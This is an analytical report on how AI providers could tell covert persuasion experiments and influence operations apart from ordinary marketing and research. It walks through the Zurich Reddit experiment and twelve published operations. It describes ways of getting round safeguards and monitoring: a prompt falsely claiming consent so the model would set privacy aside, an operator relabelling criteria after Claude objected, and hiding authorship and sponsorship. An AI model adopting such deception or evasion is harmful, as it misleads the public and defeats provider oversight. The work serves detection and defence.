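A second EU regulation, on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It requires political adverts to carry a label and identify the sponsor. Advertisers may use personal data to target political adverts online only if they collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. Profiling based on sensitive data, such as ethnicity or political opinions, is illegal even with consent. Meta and Google stopped carrying political adverts in the EU rather than operate under these rules, so campaigns there can no longer test paid adverts on Facebook or Google.

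The targeting rules exempt newsletters that parties and non-profit groups send to their own members and subscribers, unless the sender uses personal data to choose who receives which message. Splitting recipients at random between two appeals appears to be exempt because it doesn't use personal data to make that choice, but sending a pensions appeal only to older subscribers is not exempt. The United States has no general federal equivalent of this regulation.

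Research law is stricter about consent than advertising law, even when the two activities look identical. In the United States, the Common Rule, the main federal rule on human research, covers studies that federal agencies conduct or fund, and many universities apply its standards more widely. Researchers normally need informed consent and, for many studies, approval from an ethics board. A board can waive consent if the study poses minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver, and would not harm participants' rights or welfare. A company that tests its own adverts without federal money usually falls outside the rule. In the EU, data-protection law treats political opinions as sensitive, so researchers who record them need explicit consent or another legal ground, such as scientific research with safeguards.

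Ethics review does not always prevent covert experiments. In 2025 the moderators of a Reddit forum revealed that University of Zurich researchers had spent months trying to persuade its users with AI-written comments posted under invented identities, without telling them about the experiment. The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand, but its recommendations were not binding.

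### Four customers

To see whether testing itself makes a customer's conduct illegal or against the rules, we can imagine that each customer below sent one message once and measured nothing.

A retailer that tests promotional emails breaks none of the three policies. It needs the usual permission to email people, and its claims have to be true. But asking an OpenAI model to infer each shopper's personality would probably break the rule against profiling, even if the retailer then sent everyone the same email. The retailer can paste click counts into a prompt and ask for better drafts, but it can't train an AI model on Claude's output without Anthropic's authorisation. OpenAI's training rule is narrower and covers models intended as substitutes for its own. Both training rules apply whether or not the new model is used for persuasion.

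Whether a campaign may test emails to voters under its candidate's name depends on the provider. OpenAI prohibits even one such email, with or without a test. The campaign could still ask an OpenAI model for three versions of a speech, have the candidate try them on three audiences, and use the model to analyse the reactions. The OpenAI rule that comes closest to banning a step of the testing loop forbids customers to use its models to assess which voter or audience should receive which message. A campaign would break that rule by doing so once, even if it never measured a response. Anthropic and Google allow the emails if they are honest. In the EU, the campaign would also have to follow the advertising regulation if its messages count as political adverts.

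A university study with informed consent is usually lawful, but consent does not override a provider's rules. OpenAI's help page makes no exception for research, so a study that sends thousands of messages supporting a real candidate would need the company's approval. Arguments about basic income fall outside the definition of campaigning unless they concern a party, candidate or ballot measure. Anthropic's rules forbid convincing people that they are talking to a human when they are not. Researchers who compare human and AI persuaders often want to hide which is which, but Anthropic's policy has no stated exception for this, even if participants agree in advance and an ethics board approves. Google's exception for scientific work might cover such a study.

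The firm running fake citizens breaks OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, and almost certainly Google's, with its first post. Anthropic's policy prohibits even advertising the service. The firm would still be deceiving the town if it stopped testing. If it posted under its client's real name instead of inventing neighbours, Anthropic's and Google's rules would allow the testing, but whether OpenAI's did would depend on whether the posts supported or opposed a candidate.

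Whether the firm has broken the law is less clear than whether it has broken the policies. In the EU, paid posts designed to sway an election would probably count as political adverts that lack the required label and sponsor's name. In the United States, much depends on the client. Federal law bars foreign nationals from spending money to influence elections and requires many agents of foreign governments and political parties to register. A domestic firm with a domestic client may break no federal law by posing as the neighbours, so a provider could have good grounds to close the account even if there is no crime to report.

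## What do the published cases show?

The Zurich experiment is the best-documented secret test of how well commercial models persuade the public. The researchers described their method in a draft paper, journalists published some of the researchers' prompts, and Reddit let the forum's moderators release an archive of the comments. AI companies' reports on covert influence operations cover many more countries and operators, but they contain much less about what the operators measured.

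### How the Zurich experiment worked

From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The original poster awards a "delta" to comments that make them reconsider. These deltas gave the researchers public data on changed opinions, which most operators could get only by running a survey.

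*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), by researchers who have not given their names, describes the process. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with web search, first screened out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. The researchers then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three treatments. In the generic treatment, the models received only the post. In the personalised treatment, a model also inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B wrote the replies for both of these treatments. In the third treatment, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on comments that won deltas before the experiment began.

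For each post, the models produced 16 candidate replies. Another model judged them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account posted the winner. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content. Because only the winning reply was posted, the live test compared three ways of producing a reply but produced no data on the other 15 candidates.

Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* quotes the planned prompts, which forbade the model to lie about facts and real events but allowed it to make up a persona with past experiences. The forum's moderators found accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*).

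404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* shows that the prompt for guessing people's personal details falsely stated that those people had consented to the study and were sharing their data willingly. The prompt told the model that it could therefore set ethics and privacy aside. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, regard the false claim as a way around the models' safety restrictions. The claim could also have misled a human reviewer at the provider, who would have had no easy way to check it.

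The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a total of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. The draft paper, which the researchers wrote before the experiment ended, covers 1,061 posts, of which they analysed 478. Personalised replies received a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17%, and replies from the specially trained model 9%. Human commenters received one about 3% of the time.

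Two of these comparisons matter for the testing loop. Personalisation added about one percentage point, far less than the margin of error, which fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that tailoring adds very little. The only model that had learned from outcome data did worst. That comparison isn't clean, because the other treatments drew on three models instead of one, but it gives reason not to assume that past results always improve the next message.

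The experiment was not a closed loop. The training deltas came from other people's old comments, and the researchers do not report feeding the new deltas back to a model. The experiment also involved little conversation. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed an archive of 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads, about one per thread.

### Who noticed the experiment

According to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, Reddit shadow-banned 21 of the researchers' 34 accounts within two weeks. A shadow ban hides an account's posts from everyone else. Reddit did not detect the experiment, and the other 13 accounts kept posting, together adding some 10 to 15 comments a day to a forum that gets about 7,000. The researchers write that no user ever voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments.

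The experiment came to light because the researchers disclosed it. They contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after finishing, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. According to The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025), the two sides argued for more than a month in between, and the researchers refused the moderators' request for an apology. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, said that neither the moderators nor the company had known about the work. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that he also said Reddit had detected many of the fake accounts.

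There is no public sign that OpenAI or Anthropic noticed anything. Meta may have had no traffic to monitor, since anyone can run Llama on their own or rented machines. The traffic would not have stood out. Each comment required 16 drafts and 15 comparisons in a knockout tournament, or 31 model tasks, so 15 comments a day would require about 465, perhaps spread over several companies. A small shop's customer-service chatbot could easily produce more.

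The content of the requests was more revealing than their volume. A provider handling the whole process would have seen batches of alternative replies to the same person, a judge choosing among them, and sometimes a profile of the person to be persuaded. OpenAI probably also received the old winning comments as training examples, because GPT-4o is not available for download. Yet a legitimate researcher might submit similar material. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* notes that OpenAI had used posts from the same forum to test how persuasive its own models were. OpenAI worked from a downloaded copy of the posts, and Alpert and Adams add that it recruited testers to evaluate them.

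### Why critics doubt the result

The reported success rates depend on which comments are counted. The researchers excluded every post that later disappeared from the forum, which removed 583 of the 1,061 posts, or 55%. If people who delete their posts are also less willing to admit to a change of mind, this exclusion inflates the models' success rates. Dividing all 137 deltas by all 1,783 comments gives 7.7%, lower than the rate for any of the three treatments. This figure understates the models' success in one respect, because comments from shadow-banned accounts had almost no chance of earning a delta, but it is still nearly three times the human rate.

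Willison raises a more serious problem, which is that the models could invent a life story to suit each argument, while honest members could use only their own. The experiment may therefore have measured the advantage of lying about oneself, which a human writer could also gain. The archived comments support this objection. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of them claimed an identity for the writer and 65% appealed to personal experience, whereas most human comments in earlier studies of the forum made no claim to authority. They used a Llama model to label the comments and checked only samples by hand, so the percentages are approximate, but such claims were clearly common.

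Alpert and Adams also point out that the researchers had no controls for bots or trolls, so some of the posters who awarded deltas could have been language models. The Atlantic notes that the comparison with human commenters assumes that none of them used AI. Neither article shows how common either problem was, and it would have to be very common to explain a gap this wide.

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish, so outside experts may never be able to test the analysis properly. The experiment is good evidence that model-written comments with invented backstories can pass as human for four months and win arguments on a forum built for changing minds. It does little to show that models argue better than people who follow the same rules.

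### The Breakout Scale

Companies that expose influence operations usually rate each operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, from the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. Its six categories reflect how far the content has spread across platforms and beyond the operation's own accounts. Category One content stays within a single community on one platform. Category Two operations use several platforms, but hardly anyone outside the operation passes the content on. Category Three requires some sign that real audiences have picked it up. The one Category Four operation below got its material onto the radio and into local news. The highest categories involve broad public attention or an effect on policy.

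The scale measures how far an operation spreads, not whether it persuades anyone. The Zurich experiment stayed almost entirely within one forum, so it would rate near the bottom, even though it produced more direct evidence of changed opinions than any operation the companies have rated. The companies also apply the scale inconsistently. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi fake-news operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it reported no evidence that they reached a wider audience. That would probably not be enough under OpenAI's reading of Category Three, so a difference of one category between two operations means little.

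### Twelve operations

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine influence operations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two, and its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) covers one.

| Operation | What exposed it | Outcome data returned to the model? | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency | Anthropic's investigations in the region | None reported | Category Two |
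| Malaysian election platform | Anthropic's internal detection | Likes and views on dashboards; no use in rewriting reported | Category Two |
| Kenyan operator | Tip from OpenAI | None reported | Category One |
| Iranian exile network | Anthropic's internal investigations | Yes, people's replies in live conversations | Category Two |
| Radio station in the Central African Republic | Tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group | None reported | Category Four |
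| Russian state media staff | Anthropic's internal detection | None reported | No rating; one matched post had about 2,000 views |
| Iranian state propaganda bodies | Anthropic's internal investigations | None reported | Category Three |
| Bangladeshi fake news | Anthropic's internal investigations | None reported | Category Three |
| Emirati campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Anthropic's internal investigations | None reported | Category Three |
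| Two Chinese networks | OpenAI has not said | None reported; one network described a plan for testing | Category One |
| Russian-run "expert community" | OpenAI's investigation of AI-generated social media posts | None reported | Low Category Three |

### Mass production without measurement

Most of these operators used models to produce text in bulk. The French case is the largest by output. Anthropic traced about 70 invented news sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency that had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the stories. The agency's software prompted Claude to write articles in a fixed format, with set lengths and three or four links to other pages on the site, partly to improve the sites' search rankings.

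The agency sometimes had Claude rewrite one news story in opposite political directions for different audiences. Anthropic reports no comparison of how these apparent variants performed, and the agency seems to have been serving several clients with different politics. The network wrote often about the Democratic Republic of Congo, which Anthropic notes matched where its early following came from. Most of those early followers were fake personas, so the match is weak evidence that the operator was responding to its audience, and the agency would have learned very little about Congolese readers from the engagement figures.

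In Kenya, a single operator asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets that would sound like ordinary citizens. Some praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition was falling apart. The operator had already written the talking points and mainly wanted volume and a natural tone. Under a marketing name, the same person used the same template word for word to promote retail brands, with a link in every fifth post. This makes the political and commercial requests hard to tell apart from the prompts. Anthropic found no sign that the political posts reached any real people.

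The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, and scheduled the videos far in advance. Scheduling that early left little chance to react to the previous week's results.

The government-linked operations also relied on fixed instructions. Anthropic linked one campaign to officials of the United Arab Emirates, who ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and ghost-wrote testimony for the UN Human Rights Council. The campaign's operator loaded the same mission statement into hundreds of sessions. The Iranian state bodies had Claude write manuals, personas and campaign plans, and the Russian state media staff used it as a sub-editor. In each case the institution set the message, and public response did not obviously influence it.

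OpenAI's August case was more elaborate but no closer to an experiment. People in Russia used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel and publishes an index of national sovereignty that favors Russia. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the institute's website, 34 were copied from elsewhere. Typical posts got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. One operator repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of what those channels were doing. The summaries may have been used to monitor the channels or just to report to a superior, and OpenAI does not describe any performance figures in them.

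### Operations that measured something

The Malaysian platform had the most developed measurement system, but it tracked engagement, which is the wrong measure for testing persuasion. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold election manipulation as a service. The company used Claude to combine census and electoral data into profiles of all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The platform's dashboards had a setting for how many artificial views the fake accounts would give each politician, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister's account.

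A dashboard like this shows a client that the fake accounts are working. It doesn't measure how voters responded, because the platform itself produced the numbers it recorded. Someone could have used the constituency profiles to test messages on real people, but Anthropic does not report that anyone did.

In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking manager of a radio station used Claude to write contracts that required loyalty to the president and to Russia, then to score employees' articles against political criteria and recommend whom to keep. The scores influenced what the station broadcast, since writers who scored badly could lose their jobs, but they reflected the manager's wishes rather than listeners' reactions.

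A case that Anthropic classifies as surveillance comes closer to measuring an audience. A company, probably the Israeli-Singaporean firm S2T, had Claude read batches of about 25 social media posts from people in Iran and the Gulf and estimate each writer's location, demographic group and politics. The resulting briefings gave sentiment scores by nationality and recommended counter-narratives. The firm was also using the account to prepare more than 255 fake personas. With the personas in use, it could have published a message and checked whether sentiment changed. Anthropic banned the account at the pilot stage and found no evidence that the personas had been used.

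### Replies as outcome data

Only the Iranian exile network demonstrably passed people's replies to a model that was writing to them. Anthropic linked the network to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group in exile, but could not verify how much central control the group had. Operators gave a shared AI agent about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, told it that it was now that man, and used it to hold political conversations with his contacts, who were unaware of this as far as Anthropic knows. The operators also used about 52,000 archived messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

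The operation ran a closed loop only in the loose sense that each reply helped determine the next message, which is also true of any sales chatbot. Anthropic does not describe the operators scoring replies, comparing approaches, or keeping what worked. They adapted to individuals without running an experiment, though this may harm those individuals more than an A/B test would.

The Breakout Scale suits this case poorly. Anthropic rated the case Category Two based on the network's public posts and media outlets. A private conversation with someone who has an arrest record in Iran would not raise that rating, however much damage it did.

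### A plan for testing

The clearest reference to message testing comes from the first of the two Chinese networks OpenAI described. OpenAI thinks the network's operators belonged to the social media team of a private technology company that worked for provincial governments. They prompted ChatGPT in Chinese to write English comments in which they posed as Americans worried that data centres were raising their electricity bills. They also asked it to draft and polish their work reports.

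One of these reports set out a Facebook strategy that combined ordinary posts with paid advertising, "supported by iterative testing of topics, formats and audiences". This describes a testing loop almost exactly, and an operator could run one inside Facebook's advertising tools without OpenAI seeing any of the results.

Still, a work report is weak evidence that the work took place. Contractors have an incentive to make their methods sound systematic, and advertising agencies use much the same phrase in their proposals. OpenAI reports no test results, and the posts it shows from this network appeared on X. OpenAI also writes that the operators were "testing narratives" about AI infrastructure, but this seems to mean they tried various themes, because OpenAI gives no sign that they compared responses.

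The second network mostly requested large batches of short comments and cartoons attacking US tariffs. Some of its requests pointed to links with China's public security system. Most posts OpenAI found from either campaign had little or no visible engagement.

### How many were closed loops?

None of the 12 operations has been shown to be a full closed loop, in which operators use measured results to choose which messages to write or send next. The exile network qualifies only if ordinary conversation counts as such a loop. The Malaysian platform had figures, but its operators are not known to have used them to write messages. The Chinese network had a plan but is not known to have had any figures. The Zurich researchers ran a controlled comparison and recorded the results, but they did not use those results to write new comments and were not part of an influence operation.

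The same Anthropic report describes a complete closed loop in hacking, which shows that investigators can recognise one when they find it. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its malware. If a product detected it, the agents rebuilt the malware and checked again. This feedback suits automation because detection results are clear and software can read them, whereas a change of opinion is slow, noisy and usually invisible to the person who caused it. That difference may be one reason automated loops have turned up in hacking before they have in propaganda.

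Operators may also have had little reason to run live experiments. The operators with the widest reach in the set already controlled a way to reach people. The Central African operation had an FM radio station, and the Russian state media staff had television and established news sites. Most operators who depended on fake accounts failed to find an audience, so they had nobody to test messages on.

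Some operations probably also got low ratings for reach because the companies stepped in early. Anthropic gives this reason for the French network, but it probably doesn't apply there. The network's sites went up in mid-2025, and the report covers only operations that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the agency had months to attract readers with its nearly 9,000 articles.

### The limits of a selected sample

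Even if the 12 published cases were a random sample, they could not rule out closed loops in a sizeable minority of influence operations, though they might rule out closed loops being the norm. If one in ten operations on these companies' services ran a closed loop, and investigators always recognised it, a random sample of 12 would contain no closed loop 28% of the time (0.9¹²). At one in five, the figure would be about 7%.

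The sample isn't random, however, and its biases point in different directions. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. A covert operation that automatically improved its propaganda would have been both notable and novel, so the absence of one suggests that Anthropic had found none by August 2026, or none it was willing to publish. This is some evidence that such operations are rare among those the company can see.

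Investigators more easily see operators who tell the model what they are doing, so the published cases overrepresent them, and this bias is harder to correct. For example, the Iranian officials named their institutions in conversation, the Bangladeshi operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake", the Emirati instructions listed senior officials as recipients, and the Chinese contractors shared their own work reports. An operator who asks for three versions of a post and keeps the results in a spreadsheet reveals no such information.

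The published cases also leave out anyone who avoids commercial providers. OpenAI reported in February that the Chinese strategy of "cyber special operations" emphasises downloadable Chinese models run on local machines. The organisations with the most resources for testing messages could be the least likely to appear in an American company's report.

Two of Anthropic's nine cases began with an outside tip, one from OpenAI and one from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, which investigate the Wagner Group. The second tip led to the Central African operation, which had the highest reach rating. Anthropic found the other seven through its own methods, although "internal investigations" could mean anything from an automatic alert to an analyst following up a news story. The tips evidently uncovered operations that Anthropic's monitoring had not yet caught. In the Zurich case, every outside check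 failed, and the experiment came to light only when the researchers confessed.

None of these reports can show how well detection works. Calculating recall would require knowing how many operations the companies missed. Precision and the false-positive rate depend on how many honest customers they flagged, which neither company reports alongside its cases.

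## Which usage patterns separate covert experiments from marketing and research?

To find covert experiments, a provider has to determine both whether a customer is running a closed loop and whether the customer is deceiving the people who receive the messages. The flood charity runs a loop without deceiving anyone, while the Bangladeshi operator deceived his audience but is not known to have measured anything. Different usage patterns help answer each question. Those that indicate a loop do little to separate honest customers from dishonest ones, because marketers were already running the same loop before ChatGPT existed.

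### Signs of a loop

A batch of variants on one theme is the easiest sign of a covert experiment to spot, but newspapers also produce such batches every day. According to Parse.ly's *How Headline Testing works*, the company's publishing software lets an editor test up to ten headlines on one article. An editor who has written one might well ask a model for nine more. Advertisers need batches even when they aren't testing anything, because people stop noticing an advert they have seen too often.

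A fixed output format is even weaker evidence. The French agency's software requested JSON, a format other programs can read, but any customer whose software puts model text straight into a web page or an advertising slot needs something similar. The format suggests that a program is handling the text, which is true for most API customers. Uniform length can also carry over into the published posts. Jaidka and Ahmed found that the middle half of the Zurich comments ran from 200 to 256 words, a narrow range for 33 supposedly unrelated people.

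Outcome data in a later prompt and a request to rewrite the winner are two other signs, and they are much more specific to a loop. A customer who reports that version B got 50% more clicks than version A, and asks for five more like B, is almost certainly testing something. But this is also standard advertising practice. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang, 2023) reviewed 24 studies of automatic ad writing, 21 of which had an author from industry. One system learned from pairs of adverts that an online A/B test had ranked. Another was trained on pairs whose click rates differed by more than 10%, and rewrote existing adverts to attract more clicks.

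Some covert operations look like tests but are not. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian media network, who generated seven tweets with one prompt. OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts, with views ranging from 57 to more than 150,000. The most-viewed tweet came from an account with over 600,000 followers and the least-viewed from one with 827. If the user had given those view counts back to the model, they would have provided information about the accounts but almost no information about the wording.

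A Philippine case from June 2025 has the same problem. OpenAI linked ChatGPT accounts to Comm&Sense, a marketing company that was promoting President Marcos through five TikTok channels. The channels posted the same videos with different captions, and the company had ChatGPT produce statistical analyses of the operation. This is close to a caption test with outcome data. However, OpenAI thinks the analyses were for sales pitches, and the company had filled the channels with its own fake comments, so the viewing figures would have been unreliable evidence of what real viewers liked.

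Regular rounds of requests are harder to interpret. A customer running a test has to wait for responses, so they might send a batch of requests, go quiet for three days and come back with a narrower request. A shop that sends a newsletter every Thursday would show much the same pattern. Several published covert cases describe regular production, but none describes rounds of this kind.

Audience segments are common in both research and marketing. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, had models write adverts for people who scored high on openness or neuroticism, and tested them against human-written ones on 400 participants. A second study with 800 participants compared adverts built on appeals such as authority and scarcity. In RNW Media's *How to run content strategy experiments to boost traction?*, a media organisation says it shows different versions to random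 social media users and that "Literally anything can be tested", including audiences, designs and writing styles. The Chinese contractor's work report proposed testing almost the same things, and that plan was covert only because it used false American identities.

Customers can also ask for code that connects the model to publishing and analytics tools. Ordinary scheduling software publishes posts and ordinary dashboards count likes, so code that does only one of these is weak evidence. A program that reads the engagement figures and puts them into the next prompt is strong evidence of a closed loop. The published influence cases include the Bangladeshi upload script and the Malaysian dashboards, but no program that feeds engagement figures back to the model.

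This gap also appears in the DISARM Foundation's catalogue of influence techniques, which investigators use to describe operations. *Technique T0020*, "Trial Content", covers repeated testing of messages, including A/B tests of headlines, but a July 2025 copy of the entry lists no incidents. Analysts evidently expect influence operations to test their messages, but much of what a provider would look for comes from reasoning about how a testing loop works rather than from detected cases.

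### Signs of concealment

There are many more cases of concealment to learn from, and one sign of it is a set of personas that could not all belong to the customer. The Chinese contractors in OpenAI's June 2026 report posed as immigrants, workers, students, mothers, clerks and investors. The surveillance firm that Anthropic linked to S2T generated posts in four languages for personas on both sides of Iranian politics. Another Chinese operation used ChatGPT to write some comments praising the closure of the US Agency for International Development and others condemning it.

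Honest customers also request personas, so the persona's purpose matters. A customer testing a leaflet on 500 simulated voters needs the personas to read it. A firm posing as ordinary citizens online needs them to write, so it will tend to request posts, profile biographies and replies. A novelist or a company writing training exercises may request these too, but is unlikely to want 50 of them at tweet length with hashtags.

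Some requests to sound spontaneous are stronger evidence of a covert operation than others. Plenty of people ask a model to write more naturally, or to leave out em-dashes because readers associate them with AI. A Russian-linked user in OpenAI's February report did both, asking for the style of a human journalist, but a provider could infer very little from those requests alone. The operators behind the International Burke Institute went further and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian, as OpenAI reported in August. An honest translator might want to remove traces of the original language from a text, but it is harder to think of an innocent reason to hide who the author is while posting as an everyday user.

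Hidden sponsorship can show up as an instruction to leave something out, as in several cases from Anthropic's September report. The Iranian exile network left the Mojahedin's name out of its early Instagram posts to make them look neutral. The Emirati operator wrote two speeches for the UN on the condition that neither mention the UAE. The Malaysian platform took articles from Russian and Chinese state media and removed the attribution. Ghostwriters also leave their names off what they write, but the person who gives the speech has normally agreed to present it as their own.

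Even an explicit instruction to hide a persuasive purpose can be legitimate. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book, and secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% of participants chose one, compared with 61.2% with a chatbot told to promote them. Telling the chatbot to persuade people without letting them notice lowered that figure to 40.7%, and lowered participants' accuracy at picking out the promoted books from 17.9% to 9.5%.

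The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and let them reconsider whether to keep their book or take a dollar instead. A provider would have seen the instruction to persuade covertly, but a dishonest bookshop could send the same prompt. The provider would not have seen the debriefing, which happened in a survey outside the model. The study had five conditions and spread its chatbot conversations over five models, so each model handled only about 80 conversations with the covert instruction.

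Account management gives better evidence when it involves many identities. The Malaysian platform had routines to make new accounts look established before it used them. The Chinese contractors asked for code to automate logins across several social networks, and they discussed backup accounts in their work report. An operation defending an alleged cult leader in Argentina had instructions for each fake account to post 20 times a day, with daily updates on progress. Marketing agencies also log in to many accounts, but each account normally carries a client's name, and few agencies need spare identities in case a platform bans the current ones.

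Finally, a customer's requests may conflict with what it claims to be. The Malaysian platform presented itself as a defensive tool against disinformation while running its fake accounts. In the Central African case, Claude objected to the political weighting in a system for scoring staff, and the operator relabelled the criteria in neutral terms and kept the scoring. Relabelling a task without changing it is suspicious, though people with honest projects also reword requests that a model has wrongly refused.

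### How much should each sign count?

The value of a sign depends on how much more common it is in covert experiments than in legitimate accounts. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a single number:

likelihood ratio = share of covert experiments with the sign ÷ share of legitimate accounts with the sign

Multiplying the odds that an account is covert by this ratio gives the new odds once the provider has seen the sign.

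The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 80% of covert experiments and 60% of marketing accounts ask for batches of variants, which gives a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 60, or about 1.3. Suppose also that 40% of covert experiments but only 1% of marketing accounts ask for help with backup accounts, which gives a likelihood ratio of 40.

Suppose 10 customers run covert experiments and 1,000 do marketing, so the starting odds that a customer is covert are 1 to 100. Eight covert customers and 600 marketers ask for batches, so a customer who does so has a 1.3% chance of being covert, up from 1.0%. Four covert customers and ten marketers ask about backup accounts, so a customer who does so has a 29% chance of being covert, with odds of 4 to 10, forty times the starting odds.

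Even among accounts flagged by the strong sign, most are not running covert experiments. The sign also misses six of the ten covert experiments, so an account without it could still be running one. Its absence only lowers the chance of that from 1.0% to 0.6%.

A provider could try to do better by combining signs, but it can multiply their ratios only if the signs occur independently within each group. Suppose that asking for fake authors also has a ratio of 40. If the two signs were independent, their combined ratio would be 1,600, and an account with both would be 94% likely to be covert. But marketers who ask about backup accounts are already unusual. If half of them also want fake authors, compared with 90% of the covert customers who ask about backups, the second sign multiplies the odds by only 1.8, raising the chance from 29% to 42%. Personas, informal language and account management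 tend to occur together, so a provider that treats each as independent evidence will be far too confident.

Nobody has published real values for these ratios. Threat reports contain examples of covert accounts with each sign, but investigators probably found some of those accounts because of the sign, so counting them would make the sign look more common among covert accounts than it is. No report gives the share of legitimate accounts with the sign, which is just as important. A provider could estimate that share by reviewing a random sample of its own customers, if it could tell which were legitimate.

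### Four customers compared

The table shows how often each signature would be expected from the retailer, the declared campaign, the consented study and the fake-citizen firm. These frequencies are rough judgements based on the practices above, not measurements. The last column shows whether each signature has been seen in published influence cases or is inferred from how the loop works.

| Signature | Retailer | Declared campaign | Consented study | Fake-citizen firm | Basis |
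|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of variants on one theme | Often | Often | Often | Often | Cases |
| Fixed output format | Often | Often | Often | Often | Cases |
| Audience segments | Often | Often | Often | Often | Cases |
| Outcome data in later prompts | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Inferred, apart from live replies in one case |
| Requests to rewrite the winner | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes | Inferred |
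| Regular rounds timed to responses | Often | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes | Inferred |
| Code linking the model to publishing and analytics | Often | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes | Cases for each half, inferred for the whole |
| Incompatible personas as authors | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Cases |
| Requests to look spontaneous or hide the origin | Sometimes, for tone | Sometimes, for tone | Sometimes, until debriefing | Often | Cases |
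| Hidden sponsorship | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes, until debriefing | Often | Cases |
| Running accounts under many invented names | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Often | Cases |
| Claims that conflict with the stated business | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Cases |

The retailer is the easiest to rule out as a covert experimenter. Its usage may show every sign of a loop, but it wants people to know whose shoes they are buying.

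Declared campaigns have much the same profile. *Using AB Testing for Campaigns on Digital Media*, a guide from the public health organisation Vital Strategies, recommends comparing versions by clicks, sign-ups or video views, and describes small tests as worth running for the feedback they produce. A provider therefore shouldn't treat poor statistics as evidence either way, since a customer who picks a winning version after 40 clicks may be a covert operator in a hurry or a charity following ordinary advice.

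Consented studies are the only legitimate use that regularly shows signs of concealment. Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine* describes an experiment in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote propaganda on topics that real propagandists had used. About a quarter of participants agreed with the claims without reading anything, compared with 47% of those who read the human propaganda and 43% of those who read GPT-3's. The researchers then had people edit the prompts and discard some of the output. A propagandist would work the same way, and the prompts might be identical.

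### The hardest pair to separate

The declared campaign and the fake-citizen firm are very hard to tell apart when the work goes through a marketing agency. Suppose a mayor's re-election campaign has 50 volunteers who are happy to post about her but don't know what to write. Its agency asks a model for 50 short posts in the voices of ordinary residents, including a nurse, a bus driver and a retired teacher. The volunteers pick posts that fit them, change a few words and publish them under their own names. A fake-citizen firm could ask for the same 50 posts and publish them from 50 accounts it controls.

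The two requests can be identical, including the informal tone and the absence of any sponsor. The rest of the account may not distinguish them either, because agencies have many clients. Anthropic found that working advertising or marketing firms ran two of the nine influence operations it identified alongside ordinary commercial work, and the Kenyan operator used one template for both politics and retail. Comm&Sense also produced some ordinary marketing material. A classifier that judged the whole account might label it a busy agency, and one that judged only a request for 50 compliments to a mayor might label it harmless. Linking the right requests over time would help only if something in them showed who would be posting.

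In the Comm&Sense case, the posting accounts made the deception clear. The comments came from dozens of TikTok accounts that had no videos, followed nobody and typically had zero to ten followers. The sales pitches also described the five channels as part of the operation. A provider could read the pitches in its own logs but had to go to TikTok to see the accounts. If the company had written its pitches without ChatGPT, the remaining requests would have looked much more like those of an enthusiastic supporters' club.

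### What context would settle it?

A named sponsor would settle many cases if the provider could trust the name. But an operator can type any name into a prompt, and inventing a convincing organisation takes little more effort. The International Burke Institute's website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. The Emirati operator set up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one, so a provider that searched for the name would have found the real organisation, which had no connection to the account.

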